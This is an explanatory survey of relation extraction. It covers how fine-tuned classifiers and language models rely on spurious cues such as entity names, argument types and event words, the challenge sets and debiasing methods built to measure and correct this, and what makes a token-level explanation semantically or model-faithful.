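# Explainable relation extraction: can token-level explanations show when a classifier relies on spurious cues?

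## Relation classifiers and what an explanation of one should tell us

Relation extraction finds statements in text that connect two entities and stores them in a form a database can hold, usually a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use the example of a news item on the death of Mike Penner, who was survived by his brother, John, a copy editor, and his former wife, the sportswriter Lisa Dillman. One sentence yields six triples, including (Mike Penner, spouse, Lisa Dillman) and (John Penner, title, copy editor). Many such triples form a knowledge graph, which search engine companies use to answer queries. Extraction is harder than it looks. The best system in a 2015 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST missed the link between Penner and Dillman.

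Most systems extract triples through a narrower task, relation classification. A separate program first finds the entities in a sentence. The classifier then receives the sentence with two of these entities, called the arguments, marked as subject and object, and picks a label from a fixed list. The label is either a relation, such as "spouse" or "date of birth", or "no relation" if the text states none of the listed relations between the arguments. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, write the input as (s, e₁, e₂), a sentence and two spans within it, and the output as a relation r from a set R, or ∅ for "no relation". Running the classifier on every pair of entities in every sentence performs the full extraction task.

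Some studies include a "no relation" label, but *Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues, 2023) defines the task so that one of the relations always applies. Its classifier has to name a relation even when the text doesn't determine one, which affects how its mistakes should be interpreted.

The labels record what the text says rather than what is true of the world. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2005) allow annotators to tag a relation only if the sentence itself gives evidence for it. "He and his brother worked for Comcast" qualifies as a family relation. "Frank and James worked for Comcast" does not, even if the annotator knows from elsewhere in the document that Frank and James are brothers. If a classifier had learned that fact in training and labeled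 the second sentence "family", the label would be wrong even though the men are brothers.

### How a fine-tuned transformer does the task

The strongest classifiers on the standard benchmarks around 2020 were fine-tuned transformers: neural networks such as BERT or RoBERTa, which their developers first trained on large amounts of raw text and then trained further on labelled examples. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, describe a typical one. Punctuation marks go around the arguments, so that "Bill was born in Seattle" becomes "@ Bill @ was born in # Seattle #". The network splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on everything around it. The classifier takes the vectors that belong to the subject and the object, combines them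 into a single vector z, and gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(r) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot z + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot z + b_{r'})}$$

Here w_r and b_r are numbers that the classifier learned for label r, and the sum runs over all the relations plus "no relation". The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. It does all this in one pass, with no separate step that finds the verb and checks whose birth it concerns. Something similar may happen inside the vectors, but we can't tell from the output alone.

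The names of the arguments are part of the input, and in many systems so are their types (person, city, organisation). When Zhou and Chen wrote the types next to the arguments, the F1 score of their RoBERTa model on the TACRED corpus rose from 71.4% to 74.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted relations that are correct, and recall, the share of stated relations that the model finds. The gain is reasonable because types narrow the choice of relation, since an organisation's founder is usually a person and a birthplace is never a year. But a model can also end up choosing the relation from the types alone. Names carry a similar risk. An earlier model by Zhang and colleagues replaced each argument with a placeholder for its type, partly to stop the model from tying its predictions to particular entities.

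### The corpora

TACRED (Zhang et al., 2017) contains 106,264 examples from news and web text, each a sentence with a subject and an object. It has 41 relations, and 79.5% of the examples are labelled "no relation". *Re-TACRED* (2021), a relabelled version of the corpus, points out that each relation fits only certain argument types. Stanford, where TACRED originated, now advises users to consider a version with corrected labels.

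*ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus* (Walker, Strassel and colleagues, 2006), known as ACE 05, is an older dataset of annotated news, broadcasts, weblogs, forum posts and telephone speech. Its annotators also labelled each relation with one of eight syntactic classes for the construction that expresses it, such as possessive in "Microsoft's chief scientist" and verbal in "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment". With these labels, researchers can test whether a classifier needs the verb in the cases where a person does.

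*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) moved relation extraction from sentences to documents. It covers 96 relation types in the opening sections of 5,053 Wikipedia articles. At least 40.7% of its facts can be extracted only by combining several sentences. To learn that the Riddarhuset is in Sweden, for instance, a reader needs one sentence that places it in Stockholm and another that calls Stockholm the Swedish capital. Annotators marked these supporting sentences for every relation.

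### Right answers from the wrong words

In the sentence "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John" (adapted from Rosenman and colleagues), the correct label for the pair (Ed, 1561) is "date of birth". The correct label for (John, 1561) is "no relation", because the sentence doesn't give John's birth year.

Suppose there are two classifiers. One links "born" to both Ed and 1561. The other checks only that the sentence mentions a birth somewhere and that the arguments are a person and a year, a rule Rosenman and colleagues call the event+type heuristic. Both classifiers correctly label (Ed, 1561) as "date of birth". The heuristic also gives (John, 1561) that label, which adds an incorrect birth year for John, Ed's father, to the knowledge base.

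In John's case, "born" is a spurious cue, meaning text that correlates with a relation label in the data but does not express the relation between the arguments. The same word is good evidence in Ed's case. Whether a word is spurious depends on the arguments, so one cannot simply list the spurious words and remove them. Names can also be spurious cues. If a training corpus repeatedly pairs one executive with one company under the label "employee of", a classifier may assign that label to a sentence about a lawsuit between them because of the names alone.

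*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of this failure, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The moons are also smaller, so shape, location or a count of white pixels would each separate the two. The network had no way to learn from these pictures that shape was the intended cue. A fully connected network learned location, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the objects moved.

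The same thing happens in real cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Such regularities are less visible in text but no rarer. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding them, reviews work on crowdsourced datasets in which surface features such as overlapping words or a negation predict the label without reflecting the task.

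A test score therefore cannot settle whether a classifier relies on a spurious cue. Researchers normally draw the test set from the same source as the training set, so a cue that correlates with the label in one also correlates with it in the other. A correct "date of birth" for Ed earns the same score whichever classifier produced it. Only inputs that break the correlation can distinguish the two classifiers, and ordinary test sets may contain few of them. Klöser and colleagues give two examples with the same argument words, "wife" and "one": "the wife of one of my friends", and "his wife and one of my friends are coworkers". The first states a family relation and the second a working one. A classifier that uses only the argument words must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong.

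Larger language models, which extract relations from a prompt instead of using a trained output layer, have the same problem. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) describes a model that labels two language-processing tasks as being compared because both appear in the sentence, although the correct label is "no relation". *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports a related error in patient notes. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-70B wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that were positive for alcohol, against 29% of the alcohol-negative ones. The two sets of notes may differ in other ways, so the gap alone does not prove that the words about drinking caused the errors, but we would expect such a gap if they did.

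### What a highlighted word can mean

A token-level explanation is supposed to help where the score does not, by giving each word or word piece a number or mark that indicates how much it contributed to the prediction. Researchers compute these explanations in several ways, such as using gradients or deleting words and seeing how the output changes. The result is usually displayed as a sentence with some words highlighted. For (Ed, 1561), the highlights might fall on "born" and "1561".

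A sensible-looking explanation does not show that the classifier works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. In their most worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that seems sensible, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning. If it is not, a plausible explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one.

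An explanation of a relation prediction can be faithful in two senses. It is semantically faithful if the marked text expresses the predicted relation between the two given arguments, and model-faithful if the marked text determined the prediction. Readers can check semantic faithfulness by reading the sentence, but this doesn't help them check model faithfulness.

An explanation can be semantically faithful without being model-faithful, as the sentence about Ed shows. Suppose a classifier predicts "date of birth" for (Ed, 1561) merely because the arguments are a person and a year, and would predict the same relation if the verb were "died". An explanation that marks "Ed was born in 1561" is semantically faithful, and any reader would accept it, but it is not model-faithful because "was born in" did not affect the prediction. A curator reviewing triples for a knowledge base would correctly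 approve this one, but the explanation would lead them to trust the classifier too much.

Now suppose the classifier with the event+type heuristic labels (John, 1561) as "date of birth", and the explanation marks "born", "1561" and "John". The explanation is model-faithful because these words produced the label, but it is not semantically faithful because the sentence does not connect John's birth with 1561. A reader may well call it a poor explanation, but it is the more useful of the two for debugging the classifier because it shows which word caused the error. An explanation can also be model-faithful without being semantically faithful when the label is correct. A classifier that relies only on the arguments gets (Ed, 1561) right, but an accurate explanation would mark "Ed" and "1561" and leave out the only words that state the relation.

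Explanations that models write out in sentences raise the same difficulty. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) note that large language models can explain their answers in ways that sound plausible but misrepresent what influenced those answers, which can lead users to trust the models too much. Model-faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation always loses some of the process behind a prediction because it simplifies that process, so it is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, and for which models and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view.

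We therefore need to find out two things about token-level explanations of relation classifiers. One is whether they reveal when a classifier is guessing. They may not. For (Ed, 1561), a classifier that connects the birth with Ed and one that merely notices a birth may both depend on "Ed", "born" and "1561", so accurate marks could look identical for the two.

The other is how anyone would know that an explanation had revealed the guess rather than a believable picture of one. Asking people to rate the highlights cannot settle this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". A rater who sees "born" marked for (John, 1561) can tell that the marked words do not support the label, but not whether "born" led the classifier to predict that label. Finding that out requires changing the classifier or its input and observing the effect.

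## Text that predicts the relation label without expressing the relation

The spurious cues a classifier learns come from how people collected its training examples. Zhang and colleagues built TACRED from the yearly NIST evaluations, each of which supplied 100 people or organisations as queries. In every sentence of the source texts that contained one of these names, crowd workers marked a subject and an object and chose the relation between them. This produced a large corpus at a reasonable price, but it also let argument names, argument types and event words predict the label regardless of what the sentence says about the two arguments.

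### Argument names

A name that occurs only a few times in the training data may occur with only one label. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao et al., 2020) reports two such names among the errors of a BERT classifier. In TACRED's training set, "Washington" appears as an argument only under the label for a person's state of residence, and the classifier gave that label to a sentence saying that a woman was born in Washington state. "Bank of America Corp." appears only under "no relation", and the classifier missed the relation in a sentence about the bank acquiring Countrywide Financial. Researchers use the term "entity bias" for predicting a relation from the names of the arguments instead of from what the text says about them.

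TACRED grew out of a short list of queries, so the same names recur. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, counted only 420 different subject names in the 15,509 test examples. ShopperTrak, a company that estimates how many people visit shops, is the subject of 270 of those examples. This repetition makes the test narrow, because one lucky association with ShopperTrak can count many times. The classifier does not learn anything from the repetition itself, since the test sentences come from a later year's queries than the training sentences.

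Associations can also come from pretraining. Peng and colleagues point out that a pretrained network may already store knowledge about well-known entities before it is trained on any labelled examples. Perfectly balancing the names in the corpus would not remove those associations.

### Argument types

Argument types can help predict the label because the list of relations limits which labels fit a given pair of types. For example, only one of TACRED's relations connects a person with a religion. Given arguments of these two types, a classifier has to choose between "religion" and "no relation", and it may learn to pick "religion" too readily.

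Rosenman and colleagues ran a RoBERTa classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention a person and a religion. It labelled 8,156 of them, or 38%, as stating the person's religion. Of 100 that the researchers read, 42 were wrong. At that rate, the classifier would add about 3,400 unsupported claims about people's religion to a knowledge base. It made some use of the text, since going by entity types alone would have led it to label all 21,284 sentences this way, but the text constrained it much less than it should have.

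### An event anywhere in the sentence

Rosenman and colleagues describe the shortcuts by the information each one uses. The event heuristic uses only whether the sentence mentions the relation, and the type heuristic uses only the types of the two arguments. Each is of limited use alone. For the pair (Steve Jobs, 1955) in "Steve Jobs was born in California in 1955", the mention of a birth leaves open whether the label is "date of birth" or a birthplace, and the types leave open whether the date is that of a birth or a death. The event+type heuristic combines the two and gives the correct label.

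It fails when the sentence contains another pair of the same types, as with Ed, his father John and the year 1561. If annotators had labelled every pair in such sentences, the classifier would have seen "date of birth" for (Ed, 1561) next to "no relation" for (John, 1561), and it would have had to learn the difference. TACRED's annotation is not exhaustive, however, and it rarely offers that contrast. Rosenman and colleagues report that annotators labelled more than one pair in only 17.2% of the sentences, and that only 3.46% of the sentences carry two different labels. (Elsewhere in the same paper, 17.2% is the share of type-compatible pairs that have a label. On either reading, most of the contrasts are missing.)

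The choice of entity pairs makes this worse, because when a sentence states a relation, annotators are more likely to label the pair that stands in it than another pair of the same types. "No relation" labels are therefore concentrated in sentences that state none of the listed relations between any pair. In such data, whether a sentence mentions a birth predicts the label almost as well as whether it says when this person was born, so the classifier can do well in training without learning to connect the event with its arguments.

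Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent false positives, and say they annotated all the negative examples that came up during collection. But a pair such as (John, 1561) may never have come up. Labelling every pair would have been expensive, since most pairs in most sentences are unrelated. Rosenman and colleagues expect the same bias in any large corpus whose makers save effort by not labelling every pair.

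### The Challenging RE set

To test whether classifiers had learned the heuristic, Rosenman and colleagues needed real sentences in which it fails. To find them, they fine-tuned SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on TACRED and ran it over English Wikipedia. They selected sentences in which it assigned the same relation to two pairs of arguments, usually pairs that shared an argument. If a classifier predicts from one sentence that both Ed and John were born in 1561, at least one prediction is probably wrong.

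They drew 100 of these sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of the researchers judged whether the relation held for every candidate pair. The resulting Challenging RE set (CRE) has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 instances. In at least 57% of the sentences, the relation holds for one pair but not for another. Some sentences contain no true pair. In one of these, a university has 400 beds at an apartment complex, and the prediction being tested is that 400 is the number of an organisation's members.

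| Model | Training data | Accuracy where the relation holds | Accuracy where it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | TACRED | 89.7% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| BERT | TACRED | 70.0% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| KnowBERT | TACRED | 84.2% | 62.9% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | TACRED | 82.9% | 65.3% | 73.1% |
| SpanBERT | question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| BERT | question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% | 67.4% |
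| ALBERT | question answering | 71.5% | 78.8% | 75.3% |

A classifier that followed only the event+type heuristic would score close to 100% where the relation holds and close to 0% where it does not. None of the tested classifiers does that, so they must sometimes connect events with their arguments. SpanBERT's 42.5% is worse than a coin toss, but it overstates the problem because Rosenman and colleagues chose the sentences using SpanBERT's own suspicious predictions. The other three TACRED classifiers were not used in the selection, and they still accept more than a third of the false pairs.

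The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a corpus of questions about short passages, not on TACRED. Rosenman and colleagues turned each relation into two questions. To decide whether Mark founded FB, they asked who founded FB and what Mark founded, and accepted the relation if the model answered either question correctly. Each question names one of the arguments, so noticing that somebody founded something is not enough to answer it.

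These models reject false pairs more reliably, but they also miss more true ones. Part of the difference could come from a general tendency to reject pairs, which raises accuracy on false pairs and lowers it on true ones. Averaging the two accuracies helps to separate this tendency from a better ability to tell true pairs from false ones. For SpanBERT the average rises from 66.1% to 75.1%, which the tendency alone would not produce. For BERT it stays at about 67%. On TACRED's test set the question-answering models do much worse than the classifiers, with F1 scores between 52.0% and 61.4%, compared with 67.5% to 71.5%.

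Rosenman and colleagues also retrained the four classifiers on TACRED plus half of CRE, which added 5,504 examples, and tested them on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 83.4% on the false pairs and fell only from 89.5% to 85.7% on the true pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the false pairs rose from 68.0% to 82.6%. Both halves came from the same search, so some of the gain may not carry over to other text. Still, a small number of contrasting examples greatly changed the classifiers' behaviour with little effect on the standard score. SpanBERT's F1 on the TACRED test set rose only from 70.8% to 71.0%.

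They therefore advise people who build corpora to label every relevant pair in test sets. If doing the same for training data costs too much, annotators who label one pair in a sentence should at least label all the other pairs of the same types.

### What the classifier predicts from the names alone

CRE tests whether a classifier links an event to its arguments, but it provides little evidence about the influence of names. To isolate that influence, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, mask every word of a sentence except the two arguments and run the trained classifier on what is left to get the entity-only prediction.

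One of their TACRED sentences is about a farmhand called Bibi, whose fellow workers demanded that she convert to Islam. The sentence does not state that Bibi's religion is Islam, and the correct label is "no relation". A RoBERTa classifier predicted "religion", even when given only "Bibi" and "Islam".

When the classifier labelled a test example as a job title, an employer or a person's origin, it chose the same label from the names alone more than half the time. It may still have used the text in those cases. In "John, a copy editor", the text and the arguments both point to "title", and the classifier may have used both. The entity-only prediction shows that the names are enough to produce the label, but it doesn't show how much the classifier relied on them when it also had the text.

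The same researchers turned this diagnosis into a correction, called CoRE. It leaves the trained classifier as it is and adjusts its scores at test time:

$$s_{\text{CoRE}}(r) = s_{\text{sentence}}(r) - \lambda_1\, s_{\text{arguments}}(r) - \lambda_2\, s_{\text{blank}}(r)$$

Here s_sentence(r) is the classifier's score for label r given the whole sentence, and s_arguments(r) is its score given only the arguments. For s_blank(r) the arguments are masked too, so it reflects only the classifier's general bias toward the label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much to subtract, and the researchers choose them by trying values on a validation set.

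Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores "religion" at 5 and "no relation" at 4 for the Bibi sentence. For the names alone, it scores them at 4 and 1. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0, "religion" drops to 3 and "no relation" to 3.5, so the prediction changes to "no relation". A sentence that stated Bibi's religion would presumably have a higher initial score for "religion", and the prediction would stay "religion" after the subtraction.

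CoRE raised the F1 of LUKE, a transformer that represents entities as well as words, from 72.7% to 74.6% on TACRED. On a subset of the test examples, LUKE's F1, averaged over the relations, rose far more, from 51.9% to 69.3%. This larger gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected only examples in which the entity-only prediction is wrong. CoRE subtracts that prediction, so on these examples it always pushes the scores away from a wrong label.

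### Replacing the names

Masking produces text that classifiers are not given in practice. Wang, Hooi and colleagues instead kept the sentences readable and replaced the names, a procedure they call ENTRE. They first removed examples with faulty annotations, which made up more than 10% of TACRED's test set. They then collected the names of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations from Wikipedia. Each replacement is a random name of the same type, so the stated relation should stay the same.

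The procedure runs the classifier, replaces the entity names in the examples that the classifier still gets right, and repeats these steps up to 200 times. The resulting test set, ENTRED, has 12,419 sentences.

| Classifier | F1, original names | F1, replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7% | 45.0% |
| LUKE, names and types masked | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| LUKE, names masked, types shown | 44.9% | 45.9% |
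| LUKE with CoRE | 74.6% | 61.7% |
| RoBERTa (Zhou and Chen) | 74.6% | 49.3% |
| RoBERTa, names and types masked | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| RoBERTa, names masked, types shown | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa with CoRE | 74.7% | 64.2% |

The masked classifiers keep their scores when the names change because their input doesn't include the names. They score lower than the unmasked classifiers on the original test set, and LUKE without names or types performs poorly on both the original test set and the one with changed names.

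The fall from 72.7% to 45.0% is close to a worst case. If each random name had only a 1% chance of misleading the classifier on a given example, 200 independent attempts would find a misleading name about 87% of the time. The score therefore measures how often at least one of many candidate names is damaging, which is useful to someone worried about unusual inputs, but not how much worse the classifier would do on an ordinary new set of names.

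Two later studies suggest a smaller typical loss. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested their own RoBERTa classifier on ENTRED, and its F1 fell from 71.1% to 62.3%. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) report a fall from 71.1% to 63.8% for a large version of LUKE, on a test set they made with replacement names from Wikipedia. The losses are probably smaller because the names were not selected to make these particular classifiers fail. A loss of seven to nine points is still substantial, since replacing the names should not affect the prediction.

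CoRE also did less well in the 2023 RoBERTa test, where it scored 61.2% on the replaced names, slightly below the uncorrected classifier. Wang, Mo and colleagues give two reasons. CoRE was designed for a setting in which all relations count equally, but this test used their natural frequencies. Its weights also came from validation examples with the original names, where relying on names helps. CoRE is hard to rely on when the names change, because setting its weights requires knowing in advance how misleading the new names will be.

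### When names and types are fair evidence

Masking experiments show that using a name is not always a mistake. Peng and colleagues gave BERT several versions of the TACRED examples. Its F1 was 68.3% with the full sentence, 68.6% when each name was replaced by its type, and 57.0% when neutral placeholders hid the types as well. It was 46.6% with the names alone and 27.7% with the types alone. When BERT could also read the sentence, the types therefore gave it most of what it needed from the names. The relative usefulness of names and context differs between models and corpora. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020), a review of the field, describes cases in which the names alone gave better results than the text without them.

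Peng and colleagues then sorted a sample of the errors that BERT made only when placeholders replaced the names. In 42% of them, the sentence clearly stated the relation, which suggests that BERT had relied on the names to get these examples right. In 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation from the masked sentence. "The leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby" expresses a religious affiliation, but "the leader of the [object] group, [subject]" could express many different relations. In the other 27%, the masked text was ambiguous. For example, if a woman moves to a camp in an unnamed place, a reader can't tell whether the label should be for a country or a province. So more than half of these errors occurred because masking hid information that a careful reader would also use.

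Whether a classifier's use of a name is fair or spurious depends on how the name affects the decision. Knowing that Iraq is a country helps a reader identify the relation that the text states, whereas an association between Bibi and Islam supplies a relation that the text does not state. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes useful information about an entity's type from spurious information that points to relations the sentence never mentions.

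One can test this difference by changing either the text or the names in it. If the text is changed to state another relation between the same names, the prediction should change too. A person who works at Duke University should get the label "employee of", no matter how often the training data lists Duke as someone's school. Replacing the names with others of the same type, without changing the rest of the text, should leave the prediction the same. "Mary gave birth to Jerry" describes a parent and a child whatever their names are.

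A shared surname is a less clearly spurious cue, because it is a reasonable hint that two people are related, and readers use it too. One TACRED sentence is about Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher. After ENTRE replaced their names with Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, LUKE predicted "no relation", although the word "mother" was still in the sentence and should have been enough to identify the relation.

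### Blurring the names instead of hiding them

Masking removes both fair and spurious information. More recent methods try to hide which individual an argument names but keep its general character. Wang, Mo and colleagues do this in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. For each token of an argument, they find the three nearest other tokens. During training they replace the token's embedding with a random point from the region between it and these neighbours, and at test time they use the centre of that region. Ideally, a point between Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos still represents a person in business but no longer the founder of Microsoft. F1 rose from 62.3% to 68.0% on the replaced names and fell only from 71.1% to 70.8% on the original names.

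Mensah and colleagues let the network learn how much to blur. For each token of an argument with embedding x, they draw a vector z from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the network computes, and pass on the mixture

$$x' = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta z$$

with β = 0.5. All other words keep their embeddings. During training, a penalty pulls each distribution towards a standard normal one, which is the same for every name and so carries no information about any of them. The ordinary training loss pulls the other way, because the classifier still has to get the label right. The network should end up keeping only as much about an argument as the task requires. The researchers tested the method on news, financial and biomedical text.

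| Corpus | LUKE, original names | LUKE, replaced names | Debiased, original names | Debiased, replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (news and web) | 71.1% | 63.8% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| REFinD (finance) | 75.0% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| BioRED (biomedicine) | 56.9% | 51.8% | 61.2% | 58.7% |

Entity bias differs a lot between these corpora. On the financial texts, LUKE loses only 1.6 points when the entity names are replaced, and the debiased model's gain is smaller than the variation between its training runs. On the biomedical texts, the debiasing method improves the score on both the original and the replaced names. With RoBERTa on TACRED, it reaches 67.2% on the replaced names, compared with 67.5% for the earlier method of neighbouring embeddings, so it has no clear advantage there.

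Mensah and colleagues also interpret a small spread in the distribution to mean that the classifier relies on the names, and a large spread to mean that it relies on the context. Like any other account of a model's behaviour, this interpretation needs to be checked, in this case by testing whether the predictions with a small spread are the ones that change when the names do.

### Larger language models

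Prompted language models use far more knowledge about entities than a fine-tuned classifier does. In 2023, for example, Wang, Mo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it describes Gates as a founder or a visitor. GPT-3.5 answered "founder". When they replaced both names with placeholders and explained in the prompt that the subject could be Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the object Google, Microsoft or Meta, it answered "visitor".

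They tested the idea more widely on examples from Re-TACRED, in which other researchers had moved pairs of arguments into sentences that state a different relation. For each model and prompt they computed the memorisation ratio, the share of answers that give the old relation among those that give either the old or the new one. The placeholders lowered this ratio by up to 17.6 points compared with the best alternative prompt. Without an explanation of what the placeholders stood for, the ratio fell to zero, but F1 also fell from 71.8% to 37.9%, so here too hiding the names completely removed information that the model needed along with the bias.

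The memorisation ratio rose again when Gates and Microsoft had the same position in their respective lists in the explanation, apparently because GPT-3.5 could match them up. The researchers deliberately made the names conflict with the text in all these examples and left out the "no relation" cases, so the results show that the failure occurs but not how often it would occur in ordinary text.

How much a model relies on an entity's name rather than the surrounding text seems to depend on how familiar the entity is to the model. Du and colleagues measured this with questions rather than relation labels. They defined an entity's susceptibility as the difference between the model's uncertainty about the answer without a preceding context and its uncertainty with one, averaged over many contexts. In one Pythia model that they studied closely, familiar entities had lower susceptibility, so the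 contexts changed the model's answers about them less. If the same holds for relation extraction, mistakes from entity bias should be concentrated among famous people and companies.

Evidence on current models comes mostly from related tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) tests nine language models on questions about a document before and after replacing the entities in it. Six of the nine did significantly worse after the replacement on questions that require arithmetic, with drops between 4.7% and 7.2%. Only three did significantly worse on questions that require an inference from the text. Names still affect these models, but less than the GPT-3.5 example might lead one to expect.

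*Beyond Known Facts* (2026) proposes a test closer to extraction. It compares how well a system based on a language model extracts facts from 2022 and facts from 2026, with similar relations in both sets. The hypothesis is that the system will do worse on facts that the model cannot have memorised. This would measure how much a model benefits from already knowing a fact. Measuring entity bias in the strict sense requires a different comparison, in which the names stay the same and the text states another relation or none.

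## What a semantically faithful explanation of a relation must contain

The NIST evaluations behind TACRED already had a working standard for textual evidence, which required systems to submit the strings of text that justified each extracted fact. NIST (2013) wanted these strings to be concise and informative so that assessors could check them quickly. In *TAC KBP 2014 Assessment*, Ellis (2014) told assessors to accept strings that linked the two entities by the given relation without too much extraneous text. Strings that lacked some of the necessary information were "inexact-short", and strings that had all of it but too much extraneous text were "inexact-long".

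In a semantically faithful explanation of a classifier's prediction, the marked words must express the relation and tie it to the two given arguments without relying on the rest of the text, and none of them can be unnecessary.

### The conditions applied to Ed and John

A semantically faithful explanation must mark the words that express the relation as well as its two arguments. In "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", marking only "Ed" and "1561" is not enough, since 1561 could just as well be the year Ed died. "Born" has to be marked too. Ellis applies the same condition to marriages. An assessor who knows that Michelle Obama is Barack Obama's wife must still reject the answer if the text contains no clue such as "wife" or "first lady".

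The birth in this sentence is Ed's, so no selection of words from it can support the relation for (John, 1561). Someone who saw only the marked words "born", "1561" and "John" could easily miss this, because they seem to cover every part of the relation and look like a note of John's birth year. The marked words therefore have to express the relation through their grammatical connections in the sentence.

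An explanation of Ed's birth year must include "Ed" as well as "was born in 1561", because otherwise it leaves open who was born. Marking the whole sentence would include both, but it would also give (Ed, 1561) and (John, 1561) the same explanation, so readers couldn't use it to tell the right label from the wrong one. The phrase "the son of John" is superfluous for Ed's birth year, but it is the evidence for the pair (Ed, John), where "born in 1561" is superfluous.

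Whether a word is superfluous also depends on what the label is supposed to distinguish. Ellis wanted the justification for Mitt Romney's title to include "of Bain & Company", although "Mitt Romney, who was CEO" already states a title. Romney had been CEO of three organisations, and the evaluation counted each position as a separate title.

### Semantic extents

Klöser and colleagues turn these conditions into a test. They call the smallest part of a text that settles the relation its semantic extent, always relative to a decider, which can be a person or a model. A candidate is any selection of words from the sentence, in their original order, that includes both arguments. An extension adds a word to the candidate. It is consistent if the new word does not substantially reduce the influence of the words already there. A candidate c is a semantic extent if no consistent extension changes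 the decision:

$$D(c \cup \{x\}) = D(c) \quad \text{for every consistent extension } x$$

Here D(c) is the relation the decider chooses after seeing only c. The whole sentence would often pass this test too, so the search for a minimal extent starts from the arguments and stops at the first candidate that passes.

Klöser and colleagues use the example "He had previously worked at NBC Entertainment", which states that NBC Entertainment employed him. The smallest candidate for a semantic extent is the two arguments alone, "He … NBC Entertainment". This fails because adding "visits" gives "He visits NBC Entertainment", which states where he is. Adding "at" is not enough either, because "He … at NBC Entertainment" could be extended to "He waits at NBC Entertainment". When the verb is also included, giving "He … worked at NBC Entertainment", they find no consistent extension that changes the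 relation.

Some extensions are still inconsistent. "He works at AOL and visits NBC Entertainment" contains all the candidate's words (apart from the tense) but states a different relation between him and NBC. This extension does not count, because "works at" now concerns AOL and no longer affects the decision. Without that exclusion, hardly any candidate would pass, because one can nearly always write a longer sentence in which the same words apply to something else.

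"Had" and "previously" are outside the extent because past and present employment have the same label in ACE, which records tense separately. If the labels distinguished former employers from current ones, the extent would have to include a word that shows the tense.

### Where the test depends on judgement

Nobody can try every possible extension, so Klöser and colleagues assume that no label-changing extension exists if an average language user cannot think of one. People will also disagree about when a new word "substantially" reduces the influence of the others. For example, they may disagree about whether "near" does so in "He worked near NBC Entertainment". If it doesn't, "He worked NBC Entertainment" is too short and the extent must include "at".

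Negation is harder to handle. In "He never worked at NBC Entertainment", "worked" is still central to the meaning, but the sentence now means he didn't work there. This causes no trouble in ACE, because the Linguistic Data Consortium's 2005 guidelines exclude negated relations and Klöser and colleagues' classifier must always choose one of the relations. With a "no relation" label like TACRED's, adding "never" would disqualify almost any candidate.

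Excluding inconsistent extensions can also make the test accept a wrong label. Suppose a reader sees only "born 1561 John" and takes 1561 to be John's birth year. Adding "Ed" and "the son of" corrects the mistake by attaching "born" to Ed instead of John. The same kind of change made the AOL extension inconsistent, so the test, taken literally, would ignore the words that refute the label. The remedy is to require that the decider choose the same relation for the candidate as for the full sentence, as Klöser and colleagues do when they look for a model's extent.

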